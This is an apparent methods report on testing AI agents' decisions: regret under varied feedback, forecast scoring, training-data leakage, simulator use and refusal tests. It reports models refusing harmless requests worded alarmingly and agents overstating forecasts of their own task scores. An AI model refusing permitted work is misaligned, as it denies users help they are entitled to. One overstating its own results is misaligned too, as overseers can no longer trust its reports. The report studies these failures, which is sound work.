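Their theory treats hidden results differently from the worked case above. A chooser who never sees the rejected option's result compares the outcome with what that option would have paid on average. For an even chance of 100 against a certain 50, that average is also 50, so the table doesn't change. The difference matters when the gamble is better, such as a 60% chance of 2 against a certain 1. The gamble pays 1.2 on average, so someone who takes the 1 and never sees the gamble's result has an expected regret of 0.2. If θ is the weight of regret, the safe option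 is then worth 1 − 0.2θ and the gamble 1.2 − 0.4θ. With θ above 1, the chooser takes the safe option if the gamble's result will stay hidden and gambles if it will be shown.

The tester also has to decide how the result of the rejected option is determined. Battigalli and colleagues contrast an investor who stays out of the stock market but can still look up how it moved with a gambler who skips a bet at the casino and flips a coin at home, which can't tell him whether the bet would have won. In a test, the software should draw the gamble's result whatever the agent chooses, and the prompt should state this.

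A version with two gambles gives a sharper prediction. The safer one pays 60 or 40 and the riskier one pays 100 or 0, all with even chances and separate draws, so both are worth 50 on average. The agent will see the result of its own choice, plus the result of one gamble that the tester reveals in any case. If the tester always reveals the riskier gamble, choosing it is worth 5, because the other result stays hidden, and choosing the safer one is worth 4.48. If the tester always reveals the safer gamble, the two values swap. Regret thus makes the agent bolder in one condition and more cautious in the other, which a prompt that merely makes the agent more cautious overall could not do. (If the agent compares hidden results with their averages, the swap weakens to a shift from a clear preference for the safer gamble to near indifference, but the direction is the same.)

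### Rearranging the states

Another way to isolate regret is to keep each option's odds and payoffs the same but change which payoffs occur together. The example with numbered balls in the previous section did this. Regret theory favoured option B when B's winning balls included all of A's, and option A when the two sets didn't overlap. The agent must know that it will learn which ball was drawn, since the number reveals the results of both options.

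The usual way of displaying these options has a flaw that the economists Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden identified in 1993. People give an outcome more weight when a display splits it into two events, even if its total probability is unchanged. Starmer and Sugden found that this effect, called event-splitting, accounted for much of what earlier experiments had attributed to regret. B's prize takes up two rows of the table in the overlapping version (balls 1 to 33, where A also wins, and ball 34, where only B does) but one row in the separate version. Event-splitting therefore makes B look better in the overlapping version, as regret theory also predicts.

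The remedy is to add rows until each option has the same payoffs on rows of the same size in both versions:

| Overlapping: balls | A | B | Separate: balls | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33 | 100 | 96 | 1–33 | 100 | 0 |
| 34 | 0 | 96 | 34–66 | 0 | 96 |
| 35–67 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 96 |
| 68–100 | 0 | 0 | 68–100 | 0 | 0 |

A's prize fills one row of 33 balls on both sides, and B's fills one row of 33 balls and one row of 1 ball. The rows of zeros also match. If an agent's choice still moves from B towards A, event-splitting can't be the cause. The three options with identical distributions in the previous section don't need this correction, because each of their payoffs already has only one row.

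Row order is a separate problem, because language models may give more weight to whatever comes first. Shuffling the rows on every run controls for this.

### Paying not to know

If an agent expects that seeing the result of the option it rejected will be unpleasant, it should give something up to avoid seeing it. In the worked case, an agent that takes the certain 50 and expects to see the gamble's result loses 0.5 units, or 5 in the original amounts, so it should pay up to 5 to keep the result hidden. An agent without anticipated regret should pay nothing, as long as the result has no other use to it.

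This test also needs a control, because a language model might accept an offer simply because it appears in the prompt. A suitable control is an offer, at the same price, to hide the result of a gamble the agent could not have chosen, since avoiding regret would be no reason to accept it.

Avoiding information can also cost the agent money even when the information is free. Battigalli and colleagues describe a bet that wins or loses 1, and a free signal that shows whether the chance of winning is 60% or 30%, each equally likely. Without the signal, the chance is 45%, so the chooser should decline the bet and get 0. With it, the chooser can bet only when the chance is 60%, which is worth 0.1 on average. Yet a chooser whose regret weight θ is between 0.5 and 1 refuses to look, because after a good signal it would bet, and regret would lower the value of that bet to 0.2 − 0.4θ, which is less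 than 0. An agent that never opens a free forecast may be avoiding regret in this way, or it may be careless. Varying whether the agent will see how the bet turned out would help to distinguish the two.

A related test lets the agent remove an option. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) models people who know that they may regret what they order at a restaurant. There is an equal chance that beef will be worth 4 to the diner and chicken 1, or that beef will be worth 2 and chicken 4, so beef is better on average by 3 to 2.5. From a menu with both, the diner orders beef however strong the regret. But half the time chicken would have been better by 2, so a menu with both dishes is worth 3 − K, where K is the strength of regret, and a menu with only beef is worth 3. A tester would therefore have to observe the choice of restaurant, not just the order, to detect the effect of regret.

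For an agent, the equivalent is to offer, before it chooses, to delete the option it is less likely to pick. Sarver notes that people also limit their options to avoid temptation, and an agent might do so to simplify its task. A useful control is to offer to delete an option that could never turn out better than the others. An agent that only wanted to avoid regret would have no reason to delete that option, so deleting it would suggest that the agent wants a shorter list.

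### When the agent wants the information

So far, the agent has had no use for the result of the option it rejected. In repeated tasks, that result often helps with later choices, so a sensible agent may want to see it for reasons unrelated to regret.

Suppose an agent will choose ten times between a certain 50 and a machine that pays 100 either every time or never, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. If the agent sees only the result of its own choice, it should try the machine first. The first round is then worth 50 on average, and each later round is worth 75 because the agent knows which option is better, so the total is 725. If it takes the certain 50 first and tries the machine in the second round, the total falls to 700. If the agent will see the machine's result whatever it chooses, the total is 725 with either first choice.

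Announcing the feedback removes one reason to gamble, because the agent no longer has to try the machine to get that information, but anticipated regret pushes the agent toward the gamble. In a repeated test, the two effects can cancel out and look like no effect, or the information effect can be larger and produce the opposite of what regret would.

A one-shot design removes the information motive. The prompt gives the exact odds, so the agent can't learn anything about them from a result. The agent makes one choice in a fresh session, and the prompt states that no further choices follow and no notes carry over. Ruling out notes matters for agents with a memory file, because they could otherwise use the foregone result to write a lesson for their next session.

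An agent that refuses a gamble may still learn its result if another agent takes it. Battigalli and colleagues analyse a game by Cerrone, Feri and Neary in which two players each choose between a guaranteed 1 and a gamble, and both see the gamble's result if either takes it. With an even chance of winning and θ = 1, the game has two stable outcomes for any prize between 2 and 2.5, since either both players gamble or neither does. Each wants to match the other because a player who refuses alone will still see the gamble's result and may regret refusing. A tester who runs several agents in one environment can therefore create or remove the effect of anticipated regret by accident.

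### What experiments on people have found

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Dutch Postcode Lottery. It draws a postcode, and everyone there who bought a ticket wins. Residents who didn't buy one find out that they would have won. People who skip an ordinary lottery have no number, so they never learn whether they would have won. The psychologists Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters argued in 2004 that anticipated regret should therefore help to sell postcode tickets. In their surveys, the regret people expected over not playing was linked to their intention to play the postcode lottery, but not the national one. Envy could also explain this difference, because non-players in a winning street see their neighbours get rich.

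Zeelenberg and other colleagues had already run a controlled comparison in 1996, with a design like the two gambles above. People chose between a safer and a riskier gamble that they found about equally attractive, knowing that they would see the result of one particular gamble whichever they chose. They tended to choose that gamble, so the expected feedback made them more cautious when it was the safer one and bolder when it was the riskier one.

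Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024), in *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, tested how far such effects carry over to repeated choices. Participants at the University of Pittsburgh stated how much they valued a lottery ticket with three numbers, which could win $2.50, $25 or $250 and was worth $0.61 on average. The computer then drew a random cash offer. Participants took the cash if the offer was higher than their stated value and otherwise entered the lottery. The experimenter drew the winning balls from a bingo cage 30 times.

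Half of the participants had a ticket with fixed numbers on their desk, so they knew after each draw whether they would have won. The other half received a ticket only if they entered. Within each half, 80 participants set one value for all 30 draws and 80 set a new value every round. The average values, as a share of what the lottery was worth, were as follows.

| | Ticket only on entry | Fixed ticket, result always known |
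|---|---|---|
| One value for all 30 draws | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| New value each round (first round) | 92.3% | 81.3% |

When participants committed to a single value, expecting to learn the result raised that value by 6 percentage points. An increase is consistent with anticipated regret, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.30). When participants could revise their values, expecting to learn the result lowered their first value by 11 points (p = 0.04). They set that value before any draw, so they weren't reacting to results. Araujo and colleagues attribute the drop to the information motive, since participants without a fixed ticket had to enter the lottery to learn what it was like, while those with one could watch without entering.

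That explanation is incomplete. In a further version, participants received new random numbers at the start of each round, before they set a value, so they learned just as much without entering, yet their values didn't fall. An online version with 981 people found no effect of feedback in either direction, and even the largest difference in the laboratory, between committing once and revising each round, mostly disappeared. A second wave in the laboratory gave the same pattern as the first, so the researchers suspect that online participants paid less attention. Any effect of expected feedback in a one-shot choice is therefore probably small, and details of the set-up can hide or reverse it.

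Researchers have also tried to infer anticipated regret without varying the feedback. In *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others* (2021), Kumano, Hamilton and Bahrami recruited 50 pairs of people who knew each other. One member of each pair chose between two wheels of fortune, sometimes for their own earnings and sometimes for their partner's, either alone or with the partner watching. Each wheel had two possible results, and the player always saw where both wheels stopped. The researchers estimated how much the choices depended on the wheels' differences in expected value and spread, and on a measure of anticipated regret.

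Anticipated regret affected players' choices in all four conditions. Players gave it more weight when their partner watched (p = 0.005) and less when they chose for their partner, though the second result was borderline (p = 0.050). They also gave less weight to expected value when their partner watched. These findings would matter for AI agents, which mostly choose for others and often know that someone will read the log.

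But the measure itself is doubtful. If x is the better result of a wheel and y the worse one, the regret term for left over right is

|y(right) − x(left)| − |y(left) − x(right)|

As long as each wheel's worse result is below the other wheel's better one, the signs work out so that this equals

[x(left) + y(left)] − [x(right) + y(right)]

which is the difference between the wheels' totals. Take a left wheel with 200 and −50 and a right wheel with 50 and −50. The regret formula gives 250 − 100 = 150, and so do the totals, 150 − 0. The probabilities have dropped out. A player who feels no regret but treats the two results of each wheel as closer to equally likely than they are would therefore also put weight on this term. That is a common error, and a regression on choices with constant feedback can't separate it from regret. Kumano and colleagues found that players did report worse feelings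 when the other wheel had paid more, but this is evidence of experienced regret and doesn't settle what drove the choices.

### Language models in an auction

The closest thing to a feedback experiment on language models is a replication of an auction study. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A winner may regret having bid more than necessary, and a loser may regret not having bid a little more. In 2008, Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Elena Katok reported that people bid less when the feedback included how much a winner had overpaid than when it covered only missed opportunities to win.

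*Regret in Games* also leads to this prediction. If the winner never sees the losing bids, bidding higher reduces the chance of seeing an unwelcome result. Battigalli and colleagues prove that, for fixed beliefs about the rival's bids, the best bid is at least as high when losing bids stay hidden as when everyone sees them.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) ran the auction on 11 models in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, as part of a comparison with human experiments in operations management. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of LLaMA and Qwen. None was a reasoning model, and all are now old. Each simulated bidder faced two computerised rivals and made 100 bidding decisions, each of which counted for 10 auctions. The item was worth between 50 and 90 to the bidder. After every decision, the bidder received feedback on those 10 auctions. The feedback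 covered either missed opportunities alone or both missed opportunities and money "left on the table", the gap between a winning bid and the second-highest one.

DeepSeek-V3, the largest LLaMA and the three larger Qwen models bid significantly less with both kinds of feedback, as people had done. The other six models, including all three GPT models, did not. Models that showed the effect did not necessarily bid more like people overall. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each model's bids were from people's, and the two models with the smallest combined distance over both conditions, GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, did not show the effect. In further runs with one of the Qwen models, the effect appeared at some temperature settings but not at others.

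Learning alone, without anticipated regret, could produce this result, because the analysis averaged each bidder's bids over all 100 decisions, and 99 of them came after feedback. The rivals bid two thirds of what the item was worth to them, which was never more than 100, so they never bid above 67. The models did not have this information. A bidder with an item worth 90 that starts with a bid of 75 would win every auction and earn 15 each time. If it was told only about missed opportunities, the reported amount would be zero after every round, and nothing would suggest that a lower bid could also win. If it was also told how much less it could have bid and still won, it could work out that the rivals bid less. A bid of 60 would win about 81% of the time and earn about 24 on average. A bidder that cares only about profit would thus end up bidding less with both kinds of feedback than with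 the first kind alone.

It is also unclear what the models saw. The paper's appendix lists the second-highest bid among the results that every bidder receives after each block, but the main text includes it only in the winner's feedback. If all bidders received it, the two conditions differed only in whether the prompt gave the result of the subtraction.

The first bid separates anticipation from learning, because before any feedback arrives the two groups have the same information about their rivals and differ only in what they expect to find out. A tester who repeats the study should state the feedback rule in the instructions, compare first bids across many fresh sessions, and analyse later bids separately, as responses to known outcomes. The models' instructions told them to maximise profit, so a gap between first bids would be a departure from that goal.

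*Mind the (DH) Gap!* fitted a regret formula, but it did not vary what the models expected to learn after choosing, so it doesn't test whether anticipated regret changes their choices. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only what a language model is told it will learn and compares its choices.

### A clean test for an agent

Such an experiment would take few resources to run. The agent gets one choice between a certain 50 and a gamble with an even chance of a prize or nothing. The prompt specifies the odds, that the software will draw the gamble's result whatever the agent chooses, and that no further choices follow. Only the sentence about who will see the result of the rejected option varies.

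| Condition | Who sees the rejected option's result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody; the software discards it | Baseline |
| B | The agent, in its next message | Anticipated regret |
| C | Nobody; the software saves it to a file that no one opens | The effect of mentioning the result |
| D | The user, but not the agent | Concern about how the choice will look |

Condition C controls for wording. Mentioning the gamble's result may draw a language model's attention to the gamble and make the model choose it more often, even if it will never see the result. If the agent anticipates regret, its choices in B should differ from those in both A and C. If D changes the choice as much as B does, the agent may be responding to the prospect of a disappointed user, as Kumano's players did when a friend was watching. That could matter a great deal in deployment, but it is a different tendency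 from anticipated regret and should be named separately.

The announcements must be true, so in condition B the session must continue after the choice and the software must deliver the promised result. Many agent sessions end when the task does, so a model may reasonably doubt a promise of later feedback. After the choice, the tester should ask the agent which results it expects to see, and report the findings both with and without the runs in which it answers incorrectly.

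A test with a single prize could miss an effect of feedback, because a model that calculates expected value may take the certain 50 every time at a prize of 95 and the gamble every time at 105. It is better to vary the prize from 80 to 130 in steps of 5 and find where the agent starts to prefer the gamble. An agent with the penalty in the worked case switches at 110 in conditions A and C and at 100 in condition B. An agent that goes by expected value switches at 100 in every condition, and one that only dislikes risk switches at a higher prize that is the same in every condition.

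Near the switching point, choices will vary between runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of runs that take the gamble, at the 5% significance level, requires about 385 runs per condition. A rise to 70% requires about 90. The effect in the Pittsburgh laboratory was 6 points, so finding no difference with 50 runs per condition would be very weak evidence against an effect. The runs should cover a dozen or more scenarios with different wording, since 385 runs of one prompt measure only the response to that prompt. New scenarios also make it less likely that a model recognises a textbook problem. The order of the two options should vary at random.

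The two-gamble version is a good second experiment because anticipated regret should shift the choice in opposite directions depending on which gamble's result the tester always reveals. An agent that takes more risk whenever a prompt mentions extra feedback will fail this check even if it passed the first one.

If the test shows that anticipated regret changes the choice, the tester can calculate how much money the agent gives up. An agent that won't gamble for a prize below 110 when the rejected option's result stays hidden gives up as much as 5 per choice on average, a tenth of the certain amount. If its user would rather have the money, letting the agent see both results brings its switching point back to 100 in this case.

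## Testing whether the agent predicts the consequences of its actions

In the regret tests, the prompt gave the agent the odds of every outcome. In real work, an agent usually has to estimate the possible outcomes of each option and their odds itself. A tester can measure how good these estimates are without looking at which option the agent then chooses.

### Collecting the forecasts

The tester lists the available actions and the outcomes that matter to the person the agent acts for, then asks for the probability of each outcome under each action. For the lunch, with a 10% chance of rain, the correct answers are:

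| Outcome | No marquee | Marquee booked |
|---|---|---|
| It rains during lunch | 10% | 10% |
| The host pays £400 for a hall | 10% | 0% |
| The host pays £120 for a marquee | 0% | 100% |

An agent that puts the chance of paying for a hall at 10% in both columns has used the weather forecast but missed that a marquee changes that chance. Booking a marquee doesn't change the weather, so the first row tests for the opposite error of predicting an effect where there is none.

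Each outcome needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, such as "more than 1 mm of rain at the venue between noon and 3 p.m." For long tasks, the definition must also specify the end point. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asks an agent at every step for its confidence, defined as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far. The "correctness" of the current step would be a poor target because most long tasks can be done well in several ways.

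An agent that is given a list of outcomes can assign probabilities to ones it would never have thought of. The tester should therefore first ask the agent to describe in its own words what could happen under each option, and record which of the listed outcomes it mentions. The tester should then give the agent the list in fresh sessions and ask for the probabilities.

The agent should make its choice in another separate session, because an agent that has already chosen may produce a forecast that defends its choice, and one that forecasts first may consider rain only because the question mentioned it. All the sessions should have the same information and tools, except that it helps to leave the payoffs out of half of the forecasting sessions, since a model's probabilities can shift when money is involved.

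### Scoring them

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the outcome occurred and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.15 scores 0.7225 if it rains and 0.0225 if it stays dry. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the event, and (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast p equals the true chance q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual belief. If the true chance of rain is 0.30, a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.2100 on average and a forecast of 0.15 scores 0.2325, which is worse by 0.0225, or 0.15².

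A tester who has a reference probability can calculate (p − q)² without waiting for outcomes. Otherwise, the tester needs many outcomes, because the forecast of 0.15 scores better than the correct forecast of 0.30 on the 70% of days that are dry. To have an 80% chance of showing that the 0.15 forecast is worse, at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 290 separate events. Asking about one event 290 times doesn't work, because all the answers are scored against the same outcome.

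The tester needs to run the agent repeatedly because its answer varies. If the correct probability is 0.30, an agent that answers 0.15 in half of its runs and 0.45 in the other half is correct on average, but each forecast has a squared error of 0.0225. The tester should score each run and then average the scores, rather than score the average forecast.

Errors about rare outcomes barely change the Brier score, even when those outcomes are expensive. Forecasting 0 when the true chance is 0.02 worsens the expected score by only 0.0004. If that outcome would cost the host £10,000, the agent has overlooked an expected loss of £200, which is more than the price of the marquee. It therefore helps to also report the error in the probability multiplied by the outcome's cost.

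### What a competent forecaster could infer

When the tester writes the weather forecast, the forecast supplies the reference probability. With realistic material, the tester has to establish what a competent forecaster could have inferred from the same information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a benchmark of 287 yes-or-no questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, for which agents can use only information that was public before that date. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The quarter was already over, but the statistics office had not released the figure, so an agent still had to forecast it.

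On 54 of the questions, Wang and colleagues could compare agents with the price on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Most consequences of an agent's actions have no betting market, but a small panel of people or other models can take the market's place. The panel members receive exactly the information the agent had, before anyone sees a result. Each member lists possible outcomes and then gives probabilities. Outcomes that several members name independently count as foreseeable, and the average of their probabilities becomes the reference. The agent shouldn't lose marks for missing an outcome that nobody on the panel thought of, such as a burst water main.

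The panel should grade other forecasts only if its own are more accurate than forecasting from the base rate, the frequency of such events in similar cases. *rTaste* (2026) made this comparison for small research experiments that agents had designed. Forecasting from the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.240 (lower is better). The agents' forecasts for their own experiments scored 0.192, and the average forecast of six model judges, which were given only the starting paper and the agents' written plans, scored 0.179.

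Running the task twice, once with the weather forecast in the prompt and once with it available only through a tool, shows whether an agent with tools misreads the forecast or never opens it. Of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with search tools, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without them, but it read less than one page per question when it had them and improved little. How much a model improved was closely correlated with how many pages it read.

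### When the model already knows what happened

Past events are convenient for testing because their outcomes are known, but a language model may have learned those outcomes in training. Suppose a test covers past days that each had a 30% chance of rain. Without knowing the outcomes, the best possible forecaster answers 0.3 every day and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. An agent that always answers 0.15 averages 0.2325. If that agent remembers the actual weather on a fifth of the days and answers 0 or 1 for those, its average falls to 0.186, so it appears to beat the best possible forecaster.

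*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured this leakage by telling models to answer as of an earlier date. It first checked that a model knew the later fact when asked without restriction, since a model can't leak what it never learned. In one task, the model predicted a large technology company's share price a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the actual price counted as a leak. When the prompt only set the date, GPT-4o leaked in 87% of cases. When the prompt also told it not to use later information, it leaked in 7%. But its predictions were then $491 away from human analysts' predictions on average, compared with $72 before, so it avoided leaking partly by predicting badly.

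Another task asked for the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a shipwreck. When the pretended date was a week before the event, the instruction cut leakage from 67% to 38% for GPT-4o and from 60% to 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right date more than 97% of the time with or without it. These questions describe the event, so nobody could have asked them on the earlier date. They test whether a model can withhold a fact, not whether it can forecast.

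Newer models still leak. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports average leakage of 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a version of the same task. When the pretended date was one day before the event, all three leaked in 44% to 50% of cases. No prompt wording stopped the leakage, but models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that date was today, and less when the instruction came before the question than after it.

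Asking about events that the model can't know about is safer. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four agents forecast football matches before kick-off, which rules out leakage but means waiting for results. Wang and colleagues instead chose a past date that fell after their models' training, so the results were already available. They had to keep information from after that date out of the search results, so they used a second model to withhold any web page that might contain some. This model never saw the questions or the answers, because a filter with access to the answer may remove an honest forecast because it turned out to be right. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

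Under these conditions, the best agents roughly matched the betting market. They scored about 58 on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. On about a quarter of the questions, agents did worse on average than if they had answered 50%. Invented tasks such as the lunch task avoid leakage because their made-up weather can't be in a model's training data.

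### Forecasts about the agent's own work

An agent also has to predict how its own work will turn out. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own work on a task in a separate call and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon), even though the models were told in the prompt that the hidden cases differed from the ones they had worked with.

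*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found a similar gap between predicted and actual results. Agents built models to forecast financial returns and estimated the probability that their model would beat a simple benchmark on later data. In simulated samples where agents reported a positive finding, those estimates averaged between 54% and 69%, depending on the agent, but the models beat the benchmark between 8% and 48% of the time.

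The error doesn't always go in this direction. In *rTaste*, four models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave probabilities that were too high for their own experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The favourites of all four World Cup agents won more often than the agents predicted. Lowering every forecast by a fixed amount would therefore make some agents' forecasts less accurate, so a tester has to measure the error on the kind of task the agent will do.

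### Giving the agent a simulator

Some agents can use a simulator, software that predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) tested how nine vision-language models, which accept both images and text, use one. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, a smaller version of each, two Llama 4 models and three Qwen2.5-VL models. They had to cross a frozen lake full of holes, find their way around rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve box-pushing puzzles. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The prompt either omitted the simulator, offered it as an option or required its use.

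When the simulator was optional, use ranged from 7% of tasks for the smallest Qwen model to 99.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 used it in 21%. In a separate set of image questions, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it. Access to the exact simulator lowered the success rate of six models, with the largest fall, 8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, which used it most. One model's success rate did not change, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved by 1 and 2 points, which could easily be chance. Making the simulator compulsory lowered average success on all four tasks.

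The researchers had GPT-4o label the agents' failures. Many agents got stuck in loops, planning again after each simulated step without making progress. On the image questions, agents sent the video generator vague requests, got ambiguous pictures back and misread them. Agents also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured, so a plausible picture could seem to confirm a wrong guess. Simulating several options and comparing them would avoid this. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but harder tasks probably prompt more calls, so the calls may not have caused the failures.

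An agent's low use of a simulator is weak evidence that it predicts poorly. A model that can work out that the next step leads into a hole doesn't need the simulator. GPT-5 won 89% of the frozen-lake games in which the simulator was available, though it used the simulator in only 20% of them. It would be more informative to ask the model to predict the result of each move and score its predictions against the simulator, which is a perfect reference.

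None of the nine models is current, but a later study found similar behaviour. In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a video generator to use on spatial puzzles. The model often didn't call it, even when the prompt encouraged it to, and requiring it to use a video for every puzzle could lower its accuracy. The videos could be wrong, so ignoring them was sometimes sensible. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to decide when to simulate, whether to trust the result and how much to rely on it. It scored more than 10 percentage points above their baseline on both benchmarks.

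### Consequences that depend on other people

Frozen lakes and box puzzles change only when the agent moves. In a market or a negotiation, the result also depends on what others do at the same time. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can simulate such situations. They used Polymarket trades and the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and the orders all take effect at once.

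Given every player's orders, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained further on game records, predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time. Given only one player's orders, as an agent would be, it did so 21% of the time. The accuracy of GPT-6 Sol, which had no extra training, fell from 41% to 8%. In the phases where armies move and fight, no model given only its own player's orders did better than a baseline that assumed the other players would do nothing.

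These errors make plans look better than they are. An agent played ten phases of the game with a language model predicting the board after each set of orders. It succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) as it began with. When the simulating model was given only the agent's own orders, the agent succeeded more often inside GPT-6 Sol and the two Qwen models than in the real game engine. But when the researchers replayed the orders from those simulated games in the engine, the orders succeeded far less often than those the agent had chosen while playing in the engine. The opponents were a fixed program that imitates human players, and real people might be even harder to predict.

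Picking the best-looking option adds to the optimism. When the agent chose among more candidate moves, the model predicted a larger gain for the chosen move, but the actual gain hardly changed. This would happen even if the predictions were unbiased. If ten moves are equally good and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of one supply centre, the best-looking move will seem about 1.5 centres better than it is. A tester who scores only the forecast for the chosen option will therefore overestimate how overconfident the agent's forecasts are overall, which is another reason to ask about every option.

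Ni and colleagues also made changes to the agent's orders that did not affect the next board. When the models weren't shown the other players' orders, they still predicted a difference in 40% to 60% of cases. Supplying those orders cut the rate to about 30% for the Qwen models but raised it from 40% to 83% for GPT-6 Sol. An audit should include several actions that change nothing, like the marquee and the weather, because a model can describe the effects of real changes well and still predict effects that don't exist.

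### Alarming words and harmful results

A model may also respond to how a request sounds and overlook what would follow from it. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, call this consequence-blindness. They give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which merely means stopping a program. To test for it, they wrote 150 groups of four requests that cross the wording with the result of answering:

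| | Answering is harmless | Answering is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | Should answer | Should refuse |
| Calm wording | Should answer | Should refuse |

The test includes harmful requests in calm wording and harmless requests in alarming wording, so a model can't get everything right by reacting to the words alone. Twelve open models answered between 17% and 84% of these harmful requests and refused between 5% and 65% of these harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind usually did badly on the other. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered 18% of these harmful requests but refused 65% of these harmless ones.

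"Blindness" overstates these results. A model that went by wording alone would answer every calm harmful request and refuse every alarming harmless one. All twelve models answered the alarming harmless requests more often than the calm harmful ones (35% against 18% for Llama 3 8B, and 91% against 84% for a version of DeepSeek-R1). The paper's summary score uses only these two kinds of request, so it can't distinguish a model that reacts to alarming words from one that refuses many requests of every kind. To tell them apart, a tester has to compare how often a model refuses harmless requests in alarming and in calm wording.

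A model may refuse a request that it correctly predicts would do no harm, so a refusal is not reliable evidence of what it predicts. Whether forecasts govern choices needs a separate test. The same four-way design works for forecasts. In the lunch example, the tester would vary the tone of a weather report independently of its numbers, so that "storm fears grow" sometimes comes with a 10% chance of rain and "a pleasant day for most" sometimes comes with 60%. The agent's estimated chance of rain should follow the numbers.

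*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a visual counterpart with 455 harmless-sounding questions, each paired with a picture that shows the danger. An item might ask for the quickest way to warm up a room, with a photograph of a heater next to a gas canister. GPT-5.1 missed the hazard in 34.5% of cases. When the researchers rewrote the questions to state a malicious intent, it missed only 1.5%. When they kept the harmless questions and added a written safety policy for the type of hazard, it missed 7.7%, so it could recognise most of the hazards when told to look for them. An open question about consequences is therefore a harder and more realistic test than one that signals danger.

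The 34.5% overstates how often GPT-5.1 would miss hazards in ordinary use, because the researchers kept cases on which leading models had failed. This selection also exaggerates the difference between the original and rewritten questions, because they chose cases that were hard in their original form. A tester building a similar set should finalize the items before running any model on them.

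## Testing whether its predictions guide its choices

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to install a software update. If it installs the update and the update fails, the repair costs 100. Waiting costs 20. Based on the evidence, the chance of failure is 0.30, so installing costs 30 on average and waiting is better by 10. The two options would be equally good if the chance of failure were 0.20.

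### Wrong belief, or action against belief

An agent that goes ahead loses 10 on average, but the log doesn't show why it went ahead. It may have underestimated the chance of failure as 0.15, and going ahead would be the right choice if that were correct. Or it may have correctly estimated the chance at 0.30 and gone ahead anyway. Better forecasts would help only in the first case.

To separate the two, the tester asks for the probability and works out which choice would fit it. The total loss then splits into two parts, both calculated with the true chance of 0.30:

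loss from belief = cost of the choice that fits the report − cost of the best choice

loss from acting against belief = cost of the actual choice − cost of the choice that fits the report

| Reported chance | Choice that fits it | Actual choice | Loss from belief | Loss from acting against belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Go ahead | Go ahead | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.30 | Hold back | Go ahead | 0 | 10 | 10 |
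| 0.15 | Go ahead | Hold back | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent's two errors cancel, so a tester who looked only at results would pass it. Alternatively, the agent may have based its choice on a better estimate than the one it reported. In the fourth row, the reported estimate is wrong, but the error doesn't change which option is best because 0.25 and 0.30 are on the same side of the switching point.

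One set of penalties therefore reveals a belief error only if its switching point lies between the reported and correct probabilities, so the tester should vary the penalties. If the penalties for the two possible mistakes add up to 1 and the switching point is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss from belief is half the squared error of the report. For a report of 0.15 on an event that does not happen, that is 0.15² / 2, or about 0.011. The Brier score in the previous section thus measures the same loss, averaged over many possible decisions.

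### What the split looks like in language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured both predictions and choices in ten models, testing most of them both with extended reasoning and with little or none. Each prompt contained a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. The researchers built the tables so that they knew the true probability for the new case, which ranged from 2% to 98%. In separate sessions, the models estimated that probability and chose an action under nine pairs of costs.

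With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models made no serious errors when they reasoned first. The table gives some results for five features, where the largest possible loss is 1.

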